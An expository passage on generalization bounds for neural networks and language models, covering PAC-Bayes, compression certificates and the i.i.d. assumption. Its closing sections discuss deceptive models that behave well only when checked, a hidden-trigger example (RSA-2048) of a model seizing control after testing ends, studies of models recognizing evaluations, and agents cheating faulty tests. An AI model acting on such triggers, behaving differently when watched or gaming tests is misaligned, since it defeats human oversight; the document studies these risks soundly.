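On CIFAR-10, the best certified error bound was 73.8%, for a four-layer network with 9,946 weights. This is nonvacuous because random guessing gives 90% error. Most of the bound comes from the randomized network's 58.7% error on the training data. The penalty kept the posterior too close to the prior for the network to learn much. Larger networks gave vacuous bounds with a divergence of zero, so training to minimize the bound had left the posterior at the prior.

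The 2026 conference version, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, presents these as the first error-rate bounds for CIFAR-10 networks obtained without a data-dependent prior. However, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, list a certificate of 58.2% that Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 by compressing the network.

### Certificates for the network as trained

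Several recent methods certify an ordinary trained network with fixed weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) presents a computable bound that was nonvacuous for every network evaluated, including some with 600 million weights. In *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain train a second model that is easier to certify, using PAC-Bayes or compression. The original network can be wrong only where the second model is wrong or where the two disagree, so adding the upper bounds on these two rates gives an upper bound on the original network's error. On CIFAR-10, this method certified an error of at most 17.4% for a network whose test error was 5.8%.

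Göring and colleagues report certificates of 2.6% on MNIST and 12.4% on CIFAR-10, for networks with test errors of 0.6% and 4.3%. Their method is closer to cross-validation than to PAC-Bayes. They hold out a fifth of the training data, train a network on the rest, and build a simple classifier that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbors in the network's last hidden layer. They use the held-out images to bound how often this classifier is wrong and how often it disagrees with the network. They then use extra unlabeled images to bound how often the first network disagrees with the one trained on all the data. The certificate is the sum of these three bounds.

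Göring and colleagues could also have used the omitted images to measure the first network's error directly, which would have given a tighter bound. They use the simple classifier to find out whether the network's internal representation keeps the categories apart, which they believe is what makes networks generalize.

### What the bounds are for when a test set is tighter

For Dziugaite and Roy's networks, the 10,000 MNIST test images give an upper bound on error of about 3%, whereas PAC-Bayes gives 16% to 22%. Dziugaite and Roy said they wanted to explain why the networks generalize, which a test set cannot do. Their bound connects good performance to something measurable, a wide region of good solutions not far from the initial weights. They acknowledge that this is only part of an explanation. It does not explain an error as low as 3%, or why ordinary training ends in such regions.

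García-Pérez and colleagues consider it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its present state will show why deep learning works so well. The divergence adds up contributions from all the weights, although a network's behavior may depend on far fewer directions of change among them, and they think this mismatch grows with depth. A trained prior gives tighter bounds but explains less, because the theorem gives no reason why the network at the center of the prior generalizes.

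The other use is to certify a network with the same data that trained it, without setting any aside, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call self-certified learning. The certificate can also replace a validation set for choosing training settings. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, settings with lower certificates generally had lower test errors. Even for a search over 42 million settings, the union bound would add only about 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the Seeger-Maurer bound with 30,000 examples.

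Their best certificates only partly achieve this aim, because some of the data still can't be used to learn the prior. With a random prior, all the data can be used for both purposes, but the certificates are far above the test errors.

When labeled data are scarce, which is when self-certified learning should be most useful, the posterior can move very little from the prior. With 200 labeled examples, setting aside 40 as a test set leaves 160 for training and gives a Hoeffding margin of about 19 points at 95% confidence. McAllester's bound on all 200 gives a smaller margin only if the divergence is below about 8.6 nats. Dziugaite and Roy's random priors gave divergences of more than 5,000 nats. Staying below 8.6 would require a prior that was already close to a good network, for example one trained on a different and larger dataset.

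## Compression bounds, from image classifiers to language models

A prior can favor every network that has a short description, instead of being centered on particular weights. Theorists call the resulting guarantee a compression bound, because its penalty is the number of bits needed to write down the trained network. Nearly all the useful bounds for large language models are of this kind.

### What a bit costs

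Before seeing the data, the engineers fix a code, which is a rule that turns certain strings of zeros and ones, called valid strings, into networks. No valid string may be the beginning of another. If they flip a fair coin until the results form a valid string, a particular valid string of C bits comes up with probability 2^(−C). Each run of flips produces at most one valid string, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

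The engineers can therefore give each network a share 2^(−C) of the failure probability δ, where C is the length of its string. Setting Hoeffding's e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^(−C) and solving for ε gives the code-length bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network that the code can express satisfies

risk ≤ empirical risk + √( ( C ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

Each bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator. The encoding of an ordinary computer file must also include the file's length, so published versions of the bound add 2 ln C, which makes little difference for long files.

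If a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs fits into 100 kilobytes, then C is 800,000 bits and C ln 2 is about 554,500. Dividing by twice the number of photographs, 2.56 million, gives 0.217, and the square root of that is 0.465, so the bound adds about 47 percentage points to the training error. A network with a training error of 30% would get a certificate of about 77%, which is nonvacuous because random guessing among 1,000 categories has an error of 99.9%. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25.6 million weights, and at 32 bits per weight the bound would add about 1,490 points.

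Apart from the small δ term, the penalty depends only on the number of bits per training example. It reaches 100 points at about 2.9 bits per photograph. Reducing it to 10 points would require compressing the network to less than 5 kilobytes.

This bound can be small for one network and vacuous for another from the same class, so the random-label experiment does not rule out a useful result. Random labels from 1,000 categories carry about ten bits per photograph, and no code can shorten them on average. A network that has fitted them therefore cannot have a short file, and its penalty would be at least 186 points. A network that has learned real regularities may have a much shorter file, and its penalty can then be small.

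The program that decodes the file, like a prior, must be fixed before the engineers see the data. It can then contain the architecture and the random initial weights without making the file longer. Anything the engineers choose afterwards, such as the number of levels to which they round the weights, has to go into the file. Any file that decodes correctly gives a valid bound, so they don't need to find the shortest one, which no algorithm can do in general.

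Unlike most PAC-Bayes certificates, this one covers a single network with fixed weights. However, it applies to the network decoded from the compressed file, which usually differs from the network before compression.

### Compressible image classifiers

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used code length to obtain nonvacuous bounds for ImageNet classifiers in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019). A network's file becomes shorter if it has fewer trained weights or if the weights are quantized, meaning rounded to a small number of levels. The bounds apply to the compressed networks.

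Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made networks compressible from the start of training. They kept the random initial weights fixed and trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix mapped to changes in all the weights. They then quantized the list and encoded it with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common values. The 58.2% certificate for CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier came from this method, and it too covers the compressed network.

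### The first certificates for language models

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits per token. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability results in a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

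This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality needs a limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, supplied one by prediction smoothing. They mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) · model's probability + α/V.

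Smoothing gives every token a probability of at least α/V, so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/α). With α = 0.1 and 50,000 tokens, this limit is about 19 bits, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. The penalty in the bound is multiplied by the range of the loss, so a larger α reduces the penalty but makes the predictions worse. The researchers could choose α after training because they counted it as part of the file.

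SubLoRA is a training method designed to produce a short enough file. It builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which represents the change in a large weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. SubLoRA computes the entries of these thin matrices from one short list of trained numbers. Only the list needs encoding, because a random seed reproduces the rest.

They trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, a collection of web documents with more than nine billion tokens. They treated each document as one example because the tokens within it depend on one another. They estimated the training loss from 10,000 documents and added a second Hoeffding term to the bound for the sampling error. Using a sample cut the computation from three days on eight GPUs to 45 minutes on one.

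| Training method | Certificate, bits per token | Loss on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Short list only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The SubLoRA certificate is 7.8 bits above the validation loss of the ordinarily trained network. Only 1.6 bits of that gap are between the certificate and the SubLoRA network's own loss. The other 6.2 bits arise because the SubLoRA network is a much worse language model. Lotfi and colleagues report that its text is often ungrammatical.

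They also bounded the top-1 error, the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is wrong, at 96.41%, compared with more than 99.99% for random guessing. The bound on the top-100 error, which counts a mistake only if the right token is not among the model's 100 best guesses, was 58.34%. When they shuffled the tokens within each sequence during training, the top-1 bound became vacuous, so the non-vacuous bound depended on word order.

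Larger networks, with up to 849 million weights, had certificates between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, slightly better than the smallest network's on the same training data. The researchers conclude that larger models are more compressible, but the differences are small and the top-1 bounds show no clear trend with size.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

A dataset has far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counted each token as an example could remain informative for a model that compresses to a much longer file. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) proves such a bound without assuming that tokens are independent.

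For each token, the proof takes the model's average loss over fresh draws of the next token given the same preceding text, and subtracts the loss on the token that actually came. This difference averages zero whatever the preceding text was. Azuma's inequality limits the sum of such differences in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent ones. The code-length bound then holds with n equal to the number of tokens, but the risk it limits is an average over new next tokens in the dataset's existing contexts, not over new contexts.

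With nine billion tokens, severe compression no longer gives better guarantees. The new bound certified at most 10.49 bits and 90.4% top-1 error for SubLoRA. OpenAI's GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model that writes fluent text, was trained normally and then only quantized. The bound certified at most 7.61 bits and 74.8% top-1 error for this model.

To interpret such a figure, they computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from simple counts. The bound was 11.3 bits for a table of how often each token occurs, ignoring context, and 10.5 bits for a chain that looks at one preceding token. Beating random guessing is therefore a low standard for a language model. SubLoRA's bound only matches that of the one-token chain, whereas the quantized GPT-2's is well below that of any chain they tried.

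The researchers next evaluated LLaMA2, a family of models whose weights Meta released for download, on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. They used versions that others had already quantized to two bits per weight. Random guessing would give a top-1 error of 99.99%. The last column below shows the penalty from the code-length formula at exactly two bits per weight.

| Quantized model | Certified top-1 error | Certified bits per token | Approximate top-1 penalty |
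|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.50% | 4.28 | 6 points |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.85% | 4.51 | 9 points |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.26% | 6.39 | 20 points |

The model with 70 billion weights gets the worst certificate, but this does not mean that it predicts worst. Its file is ten times as long as that of the smallest model, so its penalty is about three times as large. Subtracting the penalties leaves a training error of roughly 41% for the smallest model and 38% for the largest. (The versions that Meta tuned for conversation got looser bounds than the base models.)

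These certificates cover the two-bit models, but people often run LLaMA2 with 16-bit weights. At 16 bits, the file of the 7-billion-weight model would add about 18 points to the bound instead of 6. A certificate for the unquantized model would therefore be looser but still far from vacuous. With so many tokens, a non-vacuous bound no longer requires quantization.

Nobody outside Meta knows exactly which texts LLaMA2 was trained on, but the bound does not require this knowledge because it holds for every model the code can express, however that model was found. If Amber shared no text with the training data, it would serve as a test set, and the bound would not need its penalty for file length. The penalty covers the possibility that LLaMA2 was trained on some of the same text.

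### Using the variance of the loss

Azuma's inequality allows for losses that swing across their whole range from one token to the next. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, replaced it with an inequality that takes account of how much the loss actually varies. Let c be the length of the model's file in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Leaving out the small δ terms, the two penalties are

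Azuma: range × √(c/2)

Finzi and colleagues: range × c + Σ√c,

where Σ measures the variation of the loss around its expected value. When c is well below one half and Σ is small, the second penalty is lower.

Inequalities of this type go back to David Freedman's work in 1975. The older ones use the true variance, which nobody can compute without knowing the true distribution of the next token. Finzi and colleagues instead measure how far the loss on each token lies from the average loss there would be if the token were drawn from the model's own predicted distribution. That average can be computed from the model alone.

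The worked example assumes 20 training tokens per weight, which is about the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. With three bits per weight, c is about 1/9. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and ln 50,000 is about 11, so the first term is 11/9, or 1.22 nats per token. The variation of the loss adds 0.03, smoothing adds 0.47, and the rise in training loss from quantization adds 0.10, for a total of about 1.8 nats. Azuma's inequality with a range of 11 would give about 2.6 nats before accounting for smoothing or quantization.

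In such a case the training loss is about 2 nats, so the certificate would be about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. The formula uses the original model's training loss, but the certificate applies to the quantized and smoothed version of that model.

Finzi and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers published the training data and many intermediate versions, so Finzi and colleagues could pick versions trained on about 20 tokens per weight. They quantized the weights to four bits. They had to leave out the largest model because it did not quantize properly, and for the two smallest they interpolated between the available versions. Across the models they included, the bound improved steadily with size.

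The title's claim that larger models provably generalize better needs qualification. If bits per weight and tokens per weight are fixed, c does not change with model size, and neither do the first term and the smoothing term, which make up most of the penalty. The variation of the loss and the damage from quantization do shrink, but together they contribute only a fraction of a nat. Much of the improvement in the certificate comes from the larger models' lower training loss.

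The argument that c itself should fall uses an estimate of how much information a model absorbs during training. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text token by token, using as many bits for each token as the current model's loss on it, and both train on each token as it arrives. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to send the text with the trained model, is an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights.

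If that continued, the number of nats per token would fall as models and datasets grew together. But at Pythia's sizes, this method gives a looser bound than counting quantized weights, and the researchers expect it to become tighter only at 20 to 30 billion weights. The subtracted quantity is also an estimate, whereas a strict proof would need a lower limit, so this version is better suited to explaining a trend than to certifying a model.

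### Certificates from 2026

Later work has extended compression bounds to models that generate whole answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba with about four billion weights, and used problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

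A model picks tokens at random, so its answer to the same problem can vary. The researchers handled this by treating all the random numbers as if they were drawn beforehand. The problem, the random numbers and the model then fully determine the answer, so the usual argument covers chance in both the choice of problems and the random numbers. With 64 answers per problem, the uncertainty from the random numbers was negligible.

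They first trained a "teacher" model without regard to file size. They then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting only a very small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The bound's penalty for file size depends only on the student's file, so searching for a good teacher doesn't loosen the bound. For subjects with around 450,000 problems, this penalty loosened the bound by 7 to 8 percentage points, which corresponds to a file of about one kilobyte under the code-length formula.

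The certificates are lower limits on the student's accuracy at 95% confidence. They were 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original Qwen model's. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, but the certificates do not apply to the teacher.

The file is this short because it records only the changes to Qwen. The four billion original weights are part of the decoder, and the proof requires them to be independent of the sample of problems. Zhu and colleagues treat the original model as fixed, but they drew on datasets that were public before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. If Alibaba trained it on some of the same problems, the weights are not independent of the sample, and the penalty for the changes alone would not be enough for the bound to hold.

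*Bound to Disagree*, which certifies an unmodified network through a second model, also relies mostly on pretraining when that second model is compressed. The 17.4% certificate for CIFAR-10 reported earlier came from a second model trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so that model's own guarantee was a test-set bound. With a compressed second model instead, the certificate rose to 35.1%. The compressed model's file was only about 30 bytes long because it recorded changes to a network already trained on half of the available training data. *Bound to Disagree* reports that these changes improved the network only marginally, if at all.

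The same method gave nonvacuous bounds for two unmodified language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The second models, which imitate these two, had files of about two kilobytes. Classifying reviews is much easier to imitate than writing text, and nobody has yet applied the method to text generation.

Another approach counts the internal features a model uses rather than the bits in its file. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds of 14.84 bits for the small GPT-2 and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B. Guessing gives 15.62 and 17.97. The GPT-2 bound is far looser than the 7.61 bits obtained from code length for the quantized model.

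### A claimed certificate for unmodified networks

Than and Phan claim that their computable bound certifies ordinary ImageNet networks without modification. Their method divides the space of images into 200 regions and counts how many training images fall into each. The bound is the training error plus a term computed from these counts.

The theorem assumes independent draws and a loss with a known maximum, and the researchers must choose the regions without looking at the network or the training sample. The network may depend on the sample in any way. The term added to the training error does not depend on the network or how it was trained. For the first of their three sets of regions, the bound exceeds the training error by the same 36.65 points for all 30 networks, which range from 8 million to 645 million weights.

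We can test the theorem on a lookup table of all 1.28 million training images, which only memorizes. The table depends on the sample, which the theorem permits, and its loss is always 0 or 1. Its training error is zero, so the upper bound on its true error is 36.65%, with 95% confidence. But a new photograph will almost never be an exact copy of a stored one, so the table can only guess, and a random guess among 1,000 equally common categories is wrong 99.9% of the time.

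An unlucky sample cannot explain this, since the lookup table would have the same two error rates on almost any sample. The theorem as stated is therefore false.

The mistake is in the second half of the proof, which compares the training error with the expected error in each region. The proof holds the trained network fixed and then treats the training images in a region as fresh, independent draws from that region. This is valid only if knowing the network reveals nothing about which images were in the sample. The lookup table violates this condition because it reveals every training image, and its loss on those images is zero even though its expected loss in every region is close to 1.

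The published figures for the 30 networks are not valid certificates, because the theorem would assign a figure with the same stated confidence to a program that had learned nothing. The networks' true error rates may well lie below these figures, as their measured test errors do, but the theorem gives no reason to believe so. *Bound to Disagree*, which used the bound for comparison, dismissed it as nearly trivial and noted that it did not distinguish easy datasets from hard ones, but did not dispute the theorem itself.

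The argument does work for a network chosen independently of the sample. In that case the 1.28 million images are a test set, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.1 percentage points instead of 36.65.

A valid bound for networks that depend on the sample has to penalize the lookup table for the data it memorized. In the code-length bound, this penalty would be about 186 percentage points even if the table needed only ten bits to identify each image and store its label.

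## What the i.i.d. assumption does in the proofs

Than and Phan's proof misused the independence assumption. Valid proofs also rely on the i.i.d. assumption, and different steps use different parts of it. Theorists can replace independence with weaker conditions and still get useful bounds, but they have no comparable replacement for the assumption that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.

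### Independence and the average

Hoeffding's inequality for a frozen network has a short proof. Let L be the network's risk, L̂ its empirical risk on n test photographs, and Z₁, …, Zₙ its losses on them, each between 0 and 1. For any positive number λ, L − L̂ is at least ε exactly when e^(λn(L − L̂)) is at least e^(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most

e^(−λnε) × average of [ e^(λ(L − Z₁)) × … × e^(λ(L − Zₙ)) ],

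where the average runs over all possible test sets. If the photographs are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the separate averages. Hoeffding showed that each of these is at most e^(λ²/8). The whole expression is therefore at most e^(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

The proofs use independence only to split the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. Suppose the 10,000 test photographs show 100 animals, each in 100 nearly identical poses. The network will tend to get all the pictures of one animal right or all of them wrong, so the test set gives only about 100 independent results. The margin at 95% confidence is then 12.2 points instead of 1.2.

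This step does not need identical distributions. If each photograph came from a different website, the average loss would still settle near the average of the network's risks on those websites.

### Examples that depend on earlier ones

Uploaders may see how the network labeled earlier photographs and choose their own accordingly. Let Rᵢ be the probability that the network mislabels photograph i, given everything that happened before it, and put Rᵢ in place of L in the i-th factor. Given the first n − 1 photographs, the last factor still averages at most e^(λ²/8). We can take it out, do the same for the photograph before it, and continue to the first. The result is Azuma's inequality, which has the same margin as Hoeffding's:

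average of R₁, …, Rₙ ≤ empirical risk + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The running total of the differences Rᵢ − Zᵢ is a martingale, meaning that its expected change at every step is zero. When the bound allows dependence, its left-hand side describes only the test period. If Rᵢ was zero for the first 9,000 photographs and 40% for the last 1,000, the average is 4%, but the next photograph may well have a 40% chance of a wrong label. The token-level bounds for language models have the same restriction.

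Freedman's inequality would reduce the margin for 10,000 photographs to about 0.43 percentage points if the engineers knew that the variance at each step was at most that of a 3% error rate.

Another approach assumes that dependence fades with time, a property called mixing. Suppose a camera at an animal shelter records 10,000 frames, and frames at least 50 apart are almost independent. The engineers can keep every fiftieth frame and apply Hoeffding's inequality to those 200, which gives a margin of 8.7 points. They must also add a small amount to δ for the remaining dependence. They usually have to assume how fast the dependence fades, and mixing theorems generally also assume that the distribution of a single frame stays the same over time.

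### The ghost sample

Examples are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. The VC proof applies this property to the n training examples together with an imagined second sample of the same size, often called the ghost sample.

Suppose some model's training error differs from its risk by ε or more. If n is at least 2/ε², then with probability at least one half the model's error on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its risk, in which case its errors on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. So the probability that some model in the class has a training error this far from its risk is at most twice the probability that some model's errors on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. Bounding the second probability involves only the models' errors on 2n inputs, not their unknown risks.

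The proof next pairs each training example with a ghost example and tosses a fair coin for each pair to decide whether the two trade places. Because the examples are exchangeable, these trades do not change any probability. We can therefore hold the 2n examples fixed and treat the coins as the only source of chance. For any one labeling of the inputs, Hoeffding's inequality for the coins limits the probability of a difference of ε/2 to 2e^(−nε²/8). Adding up over all labelings gives

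probability of a misleading training error ≤ 4 × (labelings of 2n inputs) × e^(−nε²/8).

For lines in the plane and 10,000 training points, the margin at 95% confidence is about 16 percentage points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma allows 1.3 trillion labelings here, and a finite class with that many models would have a margin of 3.9 percentage points.

The coins are independent by construction, so the swapping step works for any exchangeable examples. Exchangeability is not enough for the earlier step, which ties the ghost error to the risk. Suppose someone chooses between studio portraits and phone snapshots with equal probability, then takes every photograph from the chosen source. The sequence is exchangeable but not independent. A training sample of portraits can predict the error on the next batch of portraits, but it contains no information about the error on snapshots, which has half the weight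 in the risk.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, needs only exchangeability. It outputs a set of labels rather than one. The engineers take 99 labeled photographs that played no part in training and score each by how poorly the network rated the correct label. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new photograph, they output every label whose score does not exceed it. Under exchangeability, the score of the new photograph's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the set contains that label with probability at least 90%. This guarantee holds for any network, though a poor one produces large sets. The 90% is an average over possible draws of the 99 photographs, so coverage with a particular draw can be lower.

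### Why future inputs need a separate assumption

Exchangeability still requires the new photograph to have the same distribution as the other 99. Hoeffding's inequality and the VC bound limit L, which is defined as an average over the distribution that produced the sample. Applying that limit to next month's uploads requires assuming that they come from the same distribution. The proofs don't establish this, and a sharper inequality would not remove the need to assume it. If next month's distribution could be anything, the network's error rate on it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

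A bound for new conditions therefore has to assume something about the shift. One common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For losses between 0 and 1,

risk on the new distribution ≤ risk on the old one + total variation distance.

If night cameras supply a tenth of next month's uploads and the rest stay the same, the distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.1, and the certified error bound rises from 4.2% to 14.2%. The old test photographs contain no information about that fraction, so someone has to know it from another source or measure it when the new uploads arrive.

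### Random checks during use

Engineers can make test inputs representative by selecting them at random from the inputs people actually give the network. Suppose the website's network has labeled a million uploads. The engineers pick 10,000 of them at random, have people label them correctly, and find that the network mislabeled 3%. Hoeffding's 1963 paper also covers random draws without replacement, so with 95% confidence the network mislabeled at most 4.2% of the million. The uploads may depend on one another in any way and may change from month to month, because the only randomness the argument uses is the engineers' selection.

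AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah discussed this idea online in 2020 while considering Paul Christiano's proposal for answering questions that differ from those in the training data. Machine learning would first find background assumptions under which people judge the known data to be likely. A model would then learn to predict the answers people would give under those assumptions. Christiano argued that the model would never have to work outside its training distribution, because people could answer a random sample of the new questions themselves.

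Hubinger agreed that i.i.d. data would give real guarantees, such as a bound on the probability of catastrophic behavior based on how often it occurs in validation data. But he doubted that training and deployment could ever be truly alike, because a deceptive model's objective might depend more on its answers in deployment. He thought the proposal's real advantage was that people could check any answer against the truth. Checking answers at random would give them a representative picture of the model's average behavior.

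Shah replied that this was ordinary validation. If people check a random subset of deployment inputs, the checked and unchecked inputs are alike, so the i.i.d. theorem applies. He also thought random checks shared the weaknesses of i.i.d. data, since a model that could predict which answers people would check could behave well on only those. Hubinger did not expect true randomness to be hard to get.

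They came to agree that training data should resemble validation data for capability, because this makes the model perform well, and that validation data should resemble deployment data for safety, because this makes the measured performance trustworthy. The test-set bound supports this distinction, since a network trained on cartoons can have a valid certificate for photographs.

They still disagreed about how people should check answers they could not easily work out themselves. Hubinger suggested that a justification good enough to convince the checker could serve in place of the true answer. Shah objected that this assumes people are convinced only of true things. Hubinger shared the concern but pointed out that other proposals, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, make a similar assumption.

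Random checks also come late. The certificate for the million uploads covers labels the network has already given, so if those labels caused harm, the engineers would find out only afterwards.

### An input that reveals the date

*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* discusses at length an example from Christiano in which a test can fail even when the testers understand the model perfectly. The model behaves badly only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when he proposed the example. The testers cannot trigger the bad behavior because they cannot produce such an input. If someone factors the number years later, an input containing the factors would show that testing has ended.

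Shah adapted the example to forecasts of COVID cases. His imagined model gives sensible forecasts until RSA-2048 is factored, then predicts a billion cases so that people hide in their homes while it takes over. Randomly splitting the questions available today does not help, because none of them contains the factors. More test data of the same kind would shrink the statistical margin around an error rate that excludes the dangerous input. (Such an input lies outside the support of the test distribution.)

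Once the factors are public, testers can use them too. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* concludes that checks during deployment could then catch a model that simply misbehaves when it sees the factors, but could miss one that had already acted to disable the checks. A reader suggested altering the model's internals to trigger the bad behavior directly, but the reply was that a model could hide the condition in a form that takes a great deal of computation to recognize.

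### Predictions that change what they predict

The date changes whether or not anyone uses the model, but in other cases the model's own output shifts the distribution. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a theory of this called performative prediction. They write the distribution as a function of the deployed model's parameters, so each new model receives slightly different data from those used to train it.

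Suppose the average wait at a clinic is 60 minutes when the clinic publishes no forecast, and each minute of forecast wait shortens the actual wait by half a minute because people stay away. A forecaster who has studied many days without a published forecast will confidently predict 60 minutes, and a test set from those days will support the prediction. Once the clinic publishes it, the wait drops to 30. Retraining on the new data gives a forecast of 30, which raises the wait to 45. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at 40, which matches the actual wait. If people responded twice as strongly, a forecast of 60 would reduce the wait to zero, a forecast of zero would return it to 60, and retraining would keep alternating between the two forecasts.

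Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. This limit on the response replaces the assumption that the distribution stays fixed. The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, which a neural network's loss generally is not.

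### Models that recognize tests

A language model may behave differently if it can tell a safety test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the two apart when asked. The study collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether it seemed to come from a test. It reported the AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random ordinary-use transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

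An AUROC of 0.89 is possible only if the total variation distance between the two pools of transcripts is at least 0.53. The shift formula would therefore add at least 53 percentage points to a certificate, which would usually make it useless. But this is a worst-case penalty, and it counts every detectable difference between the pools, including harmless differences in topic and style. Some of the separation also reflects which model wrote the transcripts of ordinary use. Most importantly, Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test, and a model that can do so may not necessarily behave differently during one.

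The evidence is mixed on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers when they inserted or deleted statements of this awareness in the models' written reasoning.

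Recent tests of commercial models suggest that the effect depends on the model and on what it is told the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. Test error can therefore overestimate the error in real use as well as underestimate it.

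Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did respond to a plain statement that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one trap task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, but if it holds, whether test runs look like tests matters much more than how many there are.

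Developers' reports do not yet show how large the correction should be. Anthropic reported that internal signs of test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

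### Agents that copy one another

When AI agents work in teams, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

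Of 60 agents working alone, 4 (7%) cheated. If we treat these runs as independent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the cheating rate below about 22%, with 95% confidence. Vaid then put agents running the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights never changed. The 22% limit can be correct for lone agents, but it does not apply to agents whose input includes an accepted cheat.

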